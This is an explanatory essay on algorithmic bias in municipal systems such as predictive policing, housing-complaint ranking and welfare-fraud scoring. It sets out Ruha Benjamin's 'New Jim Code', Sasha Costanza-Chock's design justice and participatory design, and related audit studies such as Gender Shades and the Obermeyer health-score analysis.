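# Algorithmic bias against urban communities: Ruha Benjamin, Sasha Costanza-Chock and participatory design

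## How data about a city can disadvantage some of its residents

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to repeatedly produce worse outcomes for some groups than for others without good reason. City governments face this problem because they use software to allocate limited resources such as patrol hours, inspectors' visits and investigators' time. The software relies on records from cities that have seldom treated their districts equally, and critics argue that its outputs therefore repeat that unequal treatment. As a remedy, some propose letting the people a system ranks and scores help design it, or help decide that the city should not use it.

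One resident can meet several such systems. Take a tenant who lives on welfare, on a street with a good many burglaries, next door to a house that the landlord has carved into extra rooms without a permit. (She is a composite. The three systems below ran in Los Angeles, New York and Rotterdam.)

Police can use software known as PredPol to decide which streets to patrol. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's catalogue of crime programmes, the software uses the date, time, place and type of past crimes to predict where the most crime will happen. It marks these places on a map as boxes, each 150 metres on a side, and officers patrol them when they have spare time on shift.

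New York City has used a model to rank complaints about illegal housing conversions. Its buildings department received roughly 25,000 of these complaints a year and had about 200 inspectors to handle them, according to *Illegal Conversions*, a project page from the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics. The model ranked the complaints by likelihood of fire, using facts such as the building's age, size and value, any unpaid taxes and any earlier complaints. As of 2018, a task force inspected the top 5% first.

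In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. The model used 315 variables about each welfare recipient, including age, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation.

Training data are the past records from which a model learns patterns. In New York, these were records of five years of fires, matched to records about buildings. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as the "fraud" or "no fraud" that Rotterdam attached to people it had already investigated. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A risk score is a number used to rank people or places for attention. In Rotterdam, a benefit claimant's score could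 lead to an investigation. A feedback loop occurs when a model's output shapes the data it later learns from. For example, police officers go to an area marked on the forecast map and record the crimes they come across there, and those records are then used in the next forecast.

### Where the bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data", a common explanation for unfair results, covers too many different faults to be useful. They illustrate this with a story. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, so she collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose hiring model rates women poorly tries the same fix and collects more records of women, but the model does not improve. His records contain scores from human assessors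 who had marked women down, so the model learned the same bias from the new records.

So it matters which fault a city's system has. Suresh and Guttag identify six sources of harm. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) also identifies six, but divides them differently, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. Most of the harm in city systems comes from four sources: unequal recording, labels that record what officials decided, proxies for protected traits, and the choice of goal.

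Unequal recording can produce too many records of a place. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the hypothetical example of police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate. They register more crime there than elsewhere. The figures then seem to justify the extra attention, and the police send more officers.

A city's data can also leave out problems that some residents face, which is usually called under-reporting. Boston used a smartphone app, Street Bump, that sent the city data on road conditions while volunteers drove. Poor people are less likely to own smartphones, so the data could miss potholes in poor districts, though the city knew this and tried to correct for it. Telephone complaints have the same weakness. Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg measured it for New York and Chicago in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident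 Crowdsourcing* (2022). Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) summarise the New York result in *Scaling the Queue*, writing that some neighbourhoods report the same kind of problem three times faster than others, and that the faster ones tend to be richer, whiter and better educated.

Too many records can harm residents, and so can too few, depending on how the city uses them. A complaint about a broken boiler gets a tenant help, while a complaint about a basement flat gets the homeowner fined. In 2025, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings’ Enforcement* found that the department relied almost entirely on complaints to decide which small houses to inspect, and that seven of the ten districts with the most heavily penalised houses had incomes below the city median. The department could not tell whether houses in those districts broke the building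 code more often or only drew more complaints. It replied that it inspects without bias toward any community, and the auditors answered that they were describing an impact and had not alleged intent. No algorithm was involved, but a model that learns from complaints is subject to the same uncertainty, and MODA's fire model also used the city's complaint records.

Bias in labels is harder to notice, because a label looks like a fact. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applications and trained it on its own past admissions decisions. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, just as the human selectors had. Arrests can be a similarly biased label in policing. Suresh and Guttag point out that police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same amount of crime leads to more arrests there,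 and a model that counts arrests as crimes will overstate crime in those neighbourhoods relative to others.

Criticism of arrest data does not apply to every policing tool. One, which borrowed its method from earthquake science, used reported incidents and calls for service but not arrests, according to a National Academies account of these technologies. This keeps police decisions about whom to arrest out of the data, but the data still depend on who calls the police and what officers happen to find on patrol.

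Rotterdam labelled people "fraud" or "no fraud" only if it had chosen to investigate them, so the labels also depend on the city's earlier choices about whom to suspect. Braun and colleagues note that the people in the training data were not representative of the city's welfare recipients.

A proxy can disadvantage a group even when the data doesn't include a protected trait. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bank that refuses loans to people in one postcode because its model finds that they often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank has disadvantaged a racial group without holding data on race. Rotterdam's language variables raised the same concern, and Braun and colleagues found no stronger proxy for ethnicity among the model's inputs. Deleting such a variable is a weak remedy because other variables usually hold the same information. Deleting it may also make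 the predictions worse by removing information the city had good reason to use.

### What an address carries in American cities

The history of redlining shows how location came to carry information about race. In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced failing mortgages, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk. A grade of A meant safe, and a grade of D meant "hazardous" and was coloured red on the map. Nelson recounts in *Mapping Inequality* that the agency asked its local agents to quantify the "infiltration" of Black and foreign-born residents, and that a higher number meant a lower grade. Redlining now means refusing loans or services to people because of where they live.

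Researchers disagree about how much harm the maps themselves did. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) studied nine large cities, where over 95% of Black homeowners lived in D areas. They attribute at most 4 to 20% of that concentration to racial bias in how the maps were drawn. They argue that the lines mostly followed poverty and poor housing that earlier discrimination had already produced, and that the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages on a large scale, had its own maps. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder give the maps a larger role. They compared differences across HOLC boundaries with differences across other boundaries that had looked much the same beforehand. Over the following decades, the lower-graded sides ended up with fewer homeowners, cheaper houses and more segregation.

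The dispute makes little difference to anyone who uses addresses in a model today, because on both accounts race and place became linked, and they still are. Gupta (2022), in *Coloring Inside the Lines*, generated many plausible alternative maps by computer and found that the real ones still described racial boundaries in eleven cities in 2010. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, found that 74% of the old "hazardous" areas now have low to moderate incomes and that nearly 64% are minority neighbourhoods. According to *Spatial Fairness* (2024), zip codes still correlate with race in many parts of the country and can act as a proxy for it in mortgage and insurance decisions.

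### Who chooses the goal

Even accurate data can disadvantage some residents. Suresh and Guttag observe that a perfect count of crime might still reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. Someone also has to decide what the city should use the count for, and that decision can favour some residents over others before anyone collects data. Similarly, an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late marks down, perhaps without noticing, people who can only afford to live far away.

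Cities make the same kind of choice when they promise response times. New York's parks department, for example, promises to respond to a report of illegal tree damage within eight days. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, examine how a city should set such promises. Many agencies base them on past performance, which is realistic but also carries forward the past distribution of staff. A city could instead aim for the least delay overall or for similar delays in every borough, and these aims can conflict. When Liu and Garg simulated the options with the department's own data, the conflict was large at the extremes. Yet the city could become considerably fairer with little loss of efficiency, and some policies were both fairer and more efficient than its existing inspections. Aldridge and colleagues report something similar for a model that sorts building complaints,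 which worked 4 to 7% more slowly when they included fairness in its goal. Both results come from models, so the loss of efficiency in a working agency may differ. Still, they weaken the common defence that a fairer goal would make services too inefficient.

Suresh and Guttag mention that police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the communities being watched care more about how many people the system wrongly flags for scrutiny. Technical measures such as accuracy cannot determine which concern should weigh more.

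The software is not necessarily worse than what it replaced. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns against comparing it with an ideal world, since human officials also discriminate. Before MODA's model, New York handled conversion complaints in the order they arrived, so a building at high risk of fire could wait behind one with a harmless extra bedroom. It may be more useful to ask who sets the software's goal. At present, the agency and its supplier usually set this goal.

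### Participation and power

The idea that people should help to shape the computer systems they use or are affected by comes from Scandinavian workplaces. In the early 1970s, employers in Norway were introducing computers to plan and control production, and unions feared that their members would lose skills and influence. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard on a project in which members studied the systems planned for their own plants and decided what to demand. The agreements that followed gave workers a right to information about new systems and their own representatives on data questions. Projects in Sweden and Denmark took up the approach later in the decade, and it became known as participatory design.

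Participatory design is harder to apply in a city than in a factory. The metalworkers would use the new systems themselves, and they had a union that could bargain for them. Officials use fraud models to assess welfare claimants, who usually have no organisation to represent them. The phrase "affected residents" is meant to include everyone a city system is used to make decisions about, even if they never use it themselves.

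Residents can also be invited to take part without having a say, as urban planners had recognised before the Norwegian project began. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which describes eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials use meetings to win residents round or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Residents hear about plans, give opinions and may get a few seats on a committee, but officials remain free to ignore them. The top three are partnership, in which residents can negotiate; delegated power, in which they hold the deciding votes on a programme; and citizen control, in which they run it.

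The most important division on Arnstein's ladder is between placation and partnership. Residents can stop or change a city's plans only from partnership upward. On the lower rungs, the city can consult widely and still do what it had planned, so even a well-attended public hearing is only consultation. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was crude, writing that the real world might have 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single block. She also listed objections to full citizen control, including that it can cost more and break up public services. The ladder has lasted despite such criticisms, and Mushkani (2026) returns to the problem of tokenism in *The urban right to AI*, which looks at AI in public space.

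Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist, seeks to explain why skewed systems pass for fair ones. She uses the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing neutral or progressive. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar, argues for design justice, which involves examining who gains and who loses from a design and having affected communities lead the design work.

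## Ruha Benjamin on racism in technology that looks neutral

Ruha Benjamin, who teaches African American studies at Princeton University, spent part of her childhood at her grandmother's house off Crenshaw Boulevard in Los Angeles. In *Race after Technology* (2019), she remembers police lining boys up for pat-downs by a playground fence, and helicopters flying so low that the roof shook. She writes that data systems now monitor people without any noise they could point to, and her book is about racism that has similarly become harder to notice.

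She calls it the New Jim Code. "Jim Crow" was the popular name for the laws that segregated the American South until the 1960s. In *The New Jim Crow*, the legal scholar Michelle Alexander argued that mass imprisonment had rebuilt a racial caste system without explicit reference to race. Benjamin adapts the phrase to software. In the book's introduction, *The New Jim Code*, she applies the term to technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people promote or see as more objective or progressive than older forms of discrimination. A landlord's sign refusing Black tenants reproduces inequality, but nobody would call it objective. A screening score that turns away mostly Black applicants, bought by a landlord who wants to be fair, would meet both parts of this definition.

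### From race to code

Benjamin begins her argument before computers, treating race as a kind of tool that people made over several centuries to sort a population into ranks and then wrote into law and custom until it seemed natural. As an example of this sorting, she cites an experiment in which job seekers with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from employers than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names. The advantage was equivalent to about eight years of experience, and it persisted among employers whose advertisements promised equal opportunity.

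Software then learns the sorting from what people have written and recorded. Computer scientists at Princeton tested a program trained on text from the internet and found that it associated white-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones. Official records can contain the same pattern, with worse consequences. Auditors found that 87% of the people in California's gang database were Black or Latino. Some were under a year old, and a few of these babies were listed as having described themselves as gang members. Federal rules required the state to remove people after five years, yet some records had removal dates more than a century away.

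Apparent neutrality then makes the result hard to challenge. Benjamin's clearest example does not involve software. The first Trump administration proposed work requirements for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for those with low incomes, and some states found a way to exempt areas with high unemployment. Wealthy suburbs pull down the unemployment rate for the whole area around a city, so most Black city residents would not have qualified for the exemption, while poor white people in rural areas would. But the exemption did not mention race, so anyone who objected had to argue against a rule based on unemployment statistics.

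Benjamin judges such systems by "outcomes and not beliefs", and so disagrees with the linguist John McWhorter, who argued in *Time* that machines cannot be racist because they have no intentions, and that nobody at Google had maliciously programmed its photo software to mislabel Black people. In *Engineered Inequity*, Benjamin (2019) responds with the example of an insurance adjuster who enters credit scores into a formula. The adjuster has no malice, but her decisions reflect decades of housing policy that steered wealth to white families, because the credit scores do. Benjamin holds people responsible when they have the power to design differently, see the discriminatory effects and choose to carry on as before. On this view, a critic must show that the effect is real and that someone could have changed it, but need not prove a motive.

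### Four dimensions

Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four "dimensions" and gives each a chapter. One of them, engineered inequity, covers technology that explicitly works to amplify hierarchies. Her example is Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software trained on pictures that people had labelled. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies, and the software chose 44 winners, all but six of them white. The example fits her definition awkwardly because the organisers, who were dismayed by the result, meant to rank people by looks but apparently not by race.

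Default discrimination arises when developers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In *Default Discrimination*, Benjamin (2019) discusses a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people under arrest would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The questionnaire behind such scores asks about work, money, criminal history and neighbourhood, but not about race. Benjamin argues that the answers measure how far racism has already damaged a person's chances. She makes a similar case against PredPol.

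Coded exposure concerns who can be seen and on what terms. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak supplied photographic laboratories with "Shirley cards", pictures of a white woman used to calibrate colour, and darker faces came out underexposed. In *Coded Exposure*, Benjamin (2019) discusses this alongside Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which had a button to boost the flash. The South African government used the camera to photograph Black citizens for the passbooks that controlled their movements. Photography therefore showed Black people poorly in settings such as school yearbooks, but fairly well when it was used to police them. Black employees of Polaroid in the United States led a protest against the sales, and the company left South Africa after seven years of pressure.

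Technological benevolence describes products that offer to fix bias or injustice but may deepen it. One example is Promise, an app that Benjamin (2019) discusses in *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*. It offered counties an alternative to jailing people who could not afford bail. The company would track them by phone and GPS for $17 a day, compared with up to $200 for a jail cell. Benjamin grants that this is arguably better than jail, but objects that cheap tracking makes it easier to send people back for technical violations and that presenting the product as humane makes it hard to oppose.

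A reviewer for AI and Faith, a group concerned with religion and technology, calls the four classes "an untested taxonomy", though one with useful illustrations. That seems right, and Benjamin herself doesn't rely heavily on the boundaries between them. She writes that the differences are partly a product of marketing and that she is more interested in connections than comparisons. One city system could easily fall into several classes. A welfare fraud score, for example, ranks people openly, may not account for why some of them speak the language poorly, and exposes them to investigators.

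### Glitches, benches and bridges

In 2013 a colleague of Benjamin's was driving through Brooklyn when the Google Maps voice told her to turn on to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The street is named after Malcolm X, the Black leader assassinated in New York in 1965. Benjamin argues that a glitch like this can be "a form of evidence" about the whole system, though most people would call it a small fault in a system that otherwise works.

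Benjamin sees the mistake as ironic because teaching a computer to read X as a Roman numeral was difficult, and the voice had technically succeeded. Engineers had worked hard on a problem that mattered to them, but their solution did not account for a name that matters a great deal to many people in Brooklyn. The mistake therefore shows whose concerns set the priorities, even if no engineer disliked Malcolm X.

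A single mispronounced street name is weak evidence, though. Any rule for reading numerals will misread some names, so this error could occur even if the software handled Black history no worse than other history. To find out, someone would have to collect many errors and see whether they cluster. Benjamin's argument is stronger as advice about where to look, and she has a better example of that. In 2014 a recording of racist remarks by Donald Sterling, who owned a basketball team and many Los Angeles apartments, caused a national scandal. The Justice Department's earlier lawsuit accusing him of refusing to rent to Black and Latino tenants had caused a much smaller one. If people had treated the recording as a signal, they would have gone back to the housing records. Similarly, when a city wrongly flags a welfare claimant, it can check whether the other people it wrongly flagged have something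 in common with her.

Benjamin also compares algorithms with the physical city. Public benches often have armrests at intervals so that nobody can lie down, and she describes one with spikes that retract when the sitter puts money in a meter. Someone with nowhere to sleep notices the armrests at once, though a passer-by may not. Likewise, the people whom city software works against are often the first to understand what it does.

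Her other comparison is with the parkways that Robert Moses, a powerful New York public builder, built across Long Island in the mid-twentieth century. The political theorist Langdon Winner famously wrote that Moses made the overpasses too low for buses, keeping poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Benjamin calls the story a parable and notes that scholars still dispute both it and Moses's intentions. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the parkways were closed to buses and other commercial traffic anyway.

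Benjamin thinks her point holds despite the dispute, because what people build reflects and reinforces social hierarchies whatever the builder intended. She adds that the bridges also harm people other than their supposed targets. In 2018 a charter bus carrying teenagers home from a school trip to Europe hit one, and six people were seriously hurt. The dispute still matters because a critic who misidentifies the cause may also propose the wrong remedy. If a traffic rule kept the buses out, raising the bridges would not have let them through.

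### A health score that measured spending

Later in 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested an argument like Benjamin's with far better data than she had. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* examined commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the middle of the range.

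The researchers used the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients to compare how many chronic illnesses people with the same score had. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same help. The researchers estimated that closing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

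The bias arose because the company had trained the model to predict what a patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The model therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed compared with equally sick white patients.

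Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. It and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

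Benjamin commented on the study in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, published in the same issue of *Science*. She praised it for showing how a seemingly harmless choice of label could have life-threatening results, but objected to the idea that Black patients simply "cost less", arguing that the health system values them less. The case supports her account of how a model that does not use race as an input can reproduce racial inequality while looking neutral. It fits less well with her remark in the book that "the road to inequity is paved with technical fixes", since a technical fix removed most of the measured bias. She could answer that somebody first had to doubt that spending measured need, and that the new label did not change the unequal spending itself.

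A better score also helps patients only if the programme behind it works. Benjamin's book discusses medical "hot spotting", which began in Camden, New Jersey, in 2007. Health workers there used hospital data and maps to find the small number of patients whose care cost the most, then gave them intensive support. The method resembles police crime mapping, and it raises a recurring concern in Benjamin's work that once an institution labels someone as risky, other institutions can use that label too.

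Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested the Camden programme in *Health Care Hotspotting*, a randomised trial with 800 patients. After leaving hospital, half received visits and help from nurses, social workers and health workers, and half received ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of those who got the extra help and 61.7% of those who got ordinary care were back in hospital. Admissions fell equally sharply in both groups, so the programme would have looked successful without a comparison group. People chosen when they are at their worst tend to improve afterwards. The trial gives some support to Benjamin's suspicion of well-meant targeting because the extra care failed to keep people out of hospital, but it did not measure stigma or surveillance.

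### Whether algorithms hide discrimination or expose it

Benjamin argues that code makes discrimination harder to challenge, because there is no longer just a racist boss or banker to report. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue nearly the opposite in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A manager who turns down a Black applicant can offer a plausible reason, and may not know the real one. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the label its builders chose, or change one fact about an applicant and run the model again. Testing people this way is much harder, and in the experiment with job seekers' names, researchers had to send employers thousands of invented CVs to detect discrimination. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on that experiment and the health-care study, and co-wrote the 2018 paper with Kleinberg.

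The health-care study is good evidence for their view. It traced the bias to one decision and measured the effect of a different one, which nobody could do with ten thousand doctors. Benjamin accepts that caseworkers discriminate too, and she does not claim that people are fairer than software. Her best reply is that most researchers cannot get inside commercial algorithms and that, as she noted in *Science*, this team was unusual in having the inputs as well as the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that the advantage depends on rules that make organisations keep their data and models and let others examine them. A city that buys a secret model automates its decisions but does not get that advantage.

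Detecting a bias may not lead anyone to correct it either, as Benjamin shows with the history of the Shirley cards. Black parents had seen the fault for years and complained that their children's faces came out blurred in school photographs, but their complaints carried little weight. The industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that their products looked bad.

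Another objection is that an unequal outcome does not show what caused it. Beauty AI's winners were overwhelmingly white, but judging how much of that the software caused requires knowing how many dark-skinned people entered. The Florida risk score raises a harder version of the problem, which is partly arithmetic. Suppose a "high" score means a 60% chance of rearrest for everyone, and a "low" score means a 20% chance. In a group of 100 people where 50 score high, 60 people will not be rearrested, and 20 of them will have scored high. The score has wrongly flagged a third of those who are not rearrested. In another group of 100, where only 25 score high, it wrongly flags 10 out of 70, or one in seven. The score means the same thing for both groups, but it wrongly flags a much larger share of the first.

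Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, outside special cases, no score can avoid this conflict when groups have different rates of the recorded outcome. The gap that ProPublica found is real and harms the people it affects, but it does not by itself show that anyone built the score badly.

Benjamin can reply that the arithmetic takes the recorded rates as given. Arrests partly reflect whom the police watch, so a score that predicts rearrest equally well for everyone may only match a distorted record. She goes further and says that a prediction that matches the current crime rate is "still unjust", because selective policing produces that rate. She suggests comparing predictions with each group's share of the population instead.

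That goes too far as a general rule. Arrests for drug possession depend heavily on where officers look, but killings seldom go unrecorded, and a city that ignored where they happen would be neglecting residents who are often poor and Black themselves. Benjamin could accept this and still deny that the city has to respond with more police. But to meet the objection, she and anyone who follows her need separate evidence about how the records came to be. The health-care study had such evidence because the researchers could compare spending with illness. For crime, surveys that ask people whether they have been victims can provide some of this evidence.

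### Abolition, and doubts about design

Before the book, Benjamin (2016) called for an "abolitionist consciousness" towards science and technology. The word refers to the movement against slavery and to its modern successor, whose supporters want to replace prisons and police with spending on schools, jobs, mental health care and similar services. Abolition in this sense includes building alternatives, which Benjamin illustrates with Appolition, an app that rounds up people's purchases and puts the spare change towards bail for Black people in jail. Its founders hoped for 600 users at the start and got 8,000. By the time she wrote about it, the app had raised $230,000 and helped to free more than 65 people. Because courts return bail when a case ends, the money could be used again.

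Appolition and Promise both use phone apps to get people out of jail. Benjamin distinguishes them by asking whether a tool shrinks or extends the system of punishment, which is the most usable test in the book. For technology in general, she wants independent, enforceable audits and slower development, and she supports workers who refuse to build harmful systems. She also borrows a question from the researchers danah boyd and M. C. Elish about when an AI system is the right answer. The reviewer for AI and Faith found this chapter the least developed, and it does leave gaps. For example, a test about shrinking punishment gives New York's buildings department little help in deciding which complaints to inspect first.

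Her later books move away from particular technologies. *Viral Justice* (2022) is about how small changes in everyday life can spread, and *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) is about who gets to imagine the future that others must live in. In *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin*, a December 2024 interview with Tech Policy Press, she said that care "needs to be encoded in our infrastructure" and institutions. She added that if that looks impossible over the next three or four years, she needs to think further ahead.

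Benjamin is unsure whether "design" is the right name for any of this. She quotes Costanza-Chock's case for giving marginalised communities a part in every stage of design, comments "Sounds good, right?", and then wonders what happens to justice when it is attached to a fashionable brand. At a workshop on "subversive design", she defined design as "a colonizing project", meaning that the word had come to cover every kind of human effort. She concedes that such a broad term might help build coalitions, but it also leads to the wrong people getting credit. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a tool that helps online pieceworkers look out for one another, and found that public accounts celebrated the pair as designers and portrayed the workers as helpless.

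Benjamin writes that perhaps people should demand "just plain old liberation" instead of liberatory designs. More practically, she asks whether everyone has agreed on the problem before the designing starts. For example, a city that invites residents to help draw a fairer patrol map has already decided that they need patrols.

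## Sasha Costanza-Chock, the airport body scanner and design justice

Sasha Costanza-Chock agrees with Benjamin that good intentions do not prevent unequal results, but she is more hopeful about design if the people it harms take charge of it. (Her speaker biography for Socialism 2026, a political conference, lists both "she" and "they" among her pronouns.) Her best-known example, the airport body scanner, has much in common with a city's fraud model or patrol map. An official watches a screen, software compares one person with stored data about others, and rules determine what happens to anyone the software flags.

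### At the checkpoint

In June 2017 Costanza-Chock was flying home to Boston from a conference in Detroit. She is trans and nonbinary: her gender differs from the sex on her birth record, and she does not identify simply as a man or a woman. She describes what happened at the body scanner in "#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination," the introduction to her 2020 book. The scanner belonged to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens air passengers.

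The officer running the scanner first had to press a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The scanner then compared the passenger's body shape with a statistical norm for that sex and highlighted any differences on an outline of a human figure. Officers usually press the female button for Costanza-Chock, and the scanner highlights her groin. If they press the male button, it highlights her chest. The alarm went off this time, as she had expected it would whichever button the officer pressed.

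An alarm leads to a search by hand. TSA's policy was that the officer's gender should match the traveller's apparent gender. A male officer called out that he would do the search and walked over, but the woman at the scanner stopped him and asked Costanza-Chock which of them she preferred. Costanza-Chock preferred neither, but the procedure did not allow for that, so the woman searched her while the queue watched.

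The harm came from several parts of the system, and fixing one would not have fixed the rest. The interface required an officer to guess her sex and offered only two options. According to the TSA's web page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, officers chose the button based on how a person presented. A third button would have done little by itself, because the data contained only a male and a female norm. In *Design Justice* (2020), Costanza-Chock gives a similar example from the dating app Tinder, which in 2016 let people display other genders but still matched them as men or women.

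The algorithm then treated an unusual body shape as a sign of a hidden object, so a passenger carrying nothing could set off the alarm. The search rules would have caused trouble even with perfect software, because travellers who decline the scanner get a pat-down, and the rules recognised only male and female officers. Removing the two buttons would not obviously help passengers who have other problems at the checkpoint. Costanza-Chock mentions people who wear turbans or headscarves, disabled people with prostheses, and Black women, whose hair officers often search.

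In March 2022 TSA announced that it would replace the scanners' gender-based software with a version that it said would be more accurate and would "advance civil rights" (TSA, 2022). Defense Daily's *Leidos To Upgrade Airport Body Scanners With AI Technology* reported that the manufacturer would update more than 1,000 scanners. The new algorithm came into use in June 2023 and halved the rate of false alarms, according to TSA's 2024 page *transgender passengers*. By then travellers could also tell an officer their gender identity and ask for someone of that gender to search them.

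The search rules then changed in the other direction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes, fixed at conception, and in February TSA barred transgender officers from searching passengers. Danielle Mittereder, a transgender woman who works as an officer at Dulles airport near Washington, sued in response. Her *First Amended Complaint* (Mittereder, 2026) quotes an internal TSA document stating that officers conduct pat-downs "based on both the traveler’s and officer’s biological sex". WSB-TV reported that the Associated Press had obtained documents with the same wording. Mittereder alleges that her female colleagues now have to do more searches, and that a woman in a wheelchair had to wait while staff looked for another officer. The case was still open when she filed that complaint in February 2026.

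Under a literal reading of the new rule, a male officer would search a trans woman. How officers apply the rule is less clear, since they cannot see a traveller's sex at conception and must still go by appearance or documents. In April 2026 the Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group, noted in its guide *Passports & Travel* (2026) that trans travellers had reported increased scrutiny at borders and airports. An auditor who tested only the scanner's software would have recorded an improvement over these years and missed the change in which officers search which travellers.

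TSA's figure of 50% for the software's improvement covers all passengers, so it does not measure how often the scanner still stops trans travellers, or trans travellers who also wear a headscarf.

### Harms that one test at a time can miss

Costanza-Chock explains such combinations with two ideas from Black feminist thought. In 1990, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the term "matrix of domination" for race, class, gender and other hierarchies working together. Collins argued that these systems give almost everyone some mixture of penalty and privilege. Costanza-Chock applies this to herself at the checkpoint. She could expect a humiliating search, but as a white American citizen with a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she did not have to fear deportation. For a trans traveller without papers, the same false alarm could be far more serious.

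The related idea of intersectionality comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who in 1989 examined how American courts treated Black women's claims of discrimination at work. When Black women sued General Motors, the court found no discrimination against women, because the company had hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people, because it had hired Black men for the production line. The women were complaining about discrimination against Black women, a category the law did not include. In another case, a court doubted that a Black woman could represent women in general.

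A statistical audit that checks race and sex separately can repeat the court's mistake. For example, a fraud model might wrongly flag 20% of Black women and 20% of white men, but only 4% of Black men and 4% of white women. If the four groups are the same size, an audit by race would find that the model wrongly flags 12% of both Black and white people, and an audit by sex would find the same rate for women and men. The model would pass both audits even though it wrongly flags Black women five times as often as Black men.

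Real results are rarely so neat, but *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found a large gap of this kind. They tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They calculated how often each program was wrong.

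| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's program was wrong about 20.3% of all the women and 22.4% of all the darker-skinned people, but neither figure shows that it was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women. A test of Face++ on men alone would even have suggested that skin colour made no difference to its accuracy.

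The companies responded quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publicity caused much of the improvement. In 2020, during the protests over police violence that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Microsoft withdrew its gender-guessing feature in 2022. The method of testing is still relevant, although the 2018 error rates are out of date.

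Buolamwini and Gebru's test could not measure errors about nonbinary people, such as Costanza-Chock, because it sorted every face as male or female, as the programs did. Groups also shrink quickly as an auditor adds traits. Six traits with two values each produce 64 groups, so a sample of 1,000 people would put about 16 in each, too few to tell a pattern from chance. Costanza-Chock recognises that each extra trait makes an audit more complex and can make it slower and more expensive, but she would at least include the traits that American discrimination law already protects.

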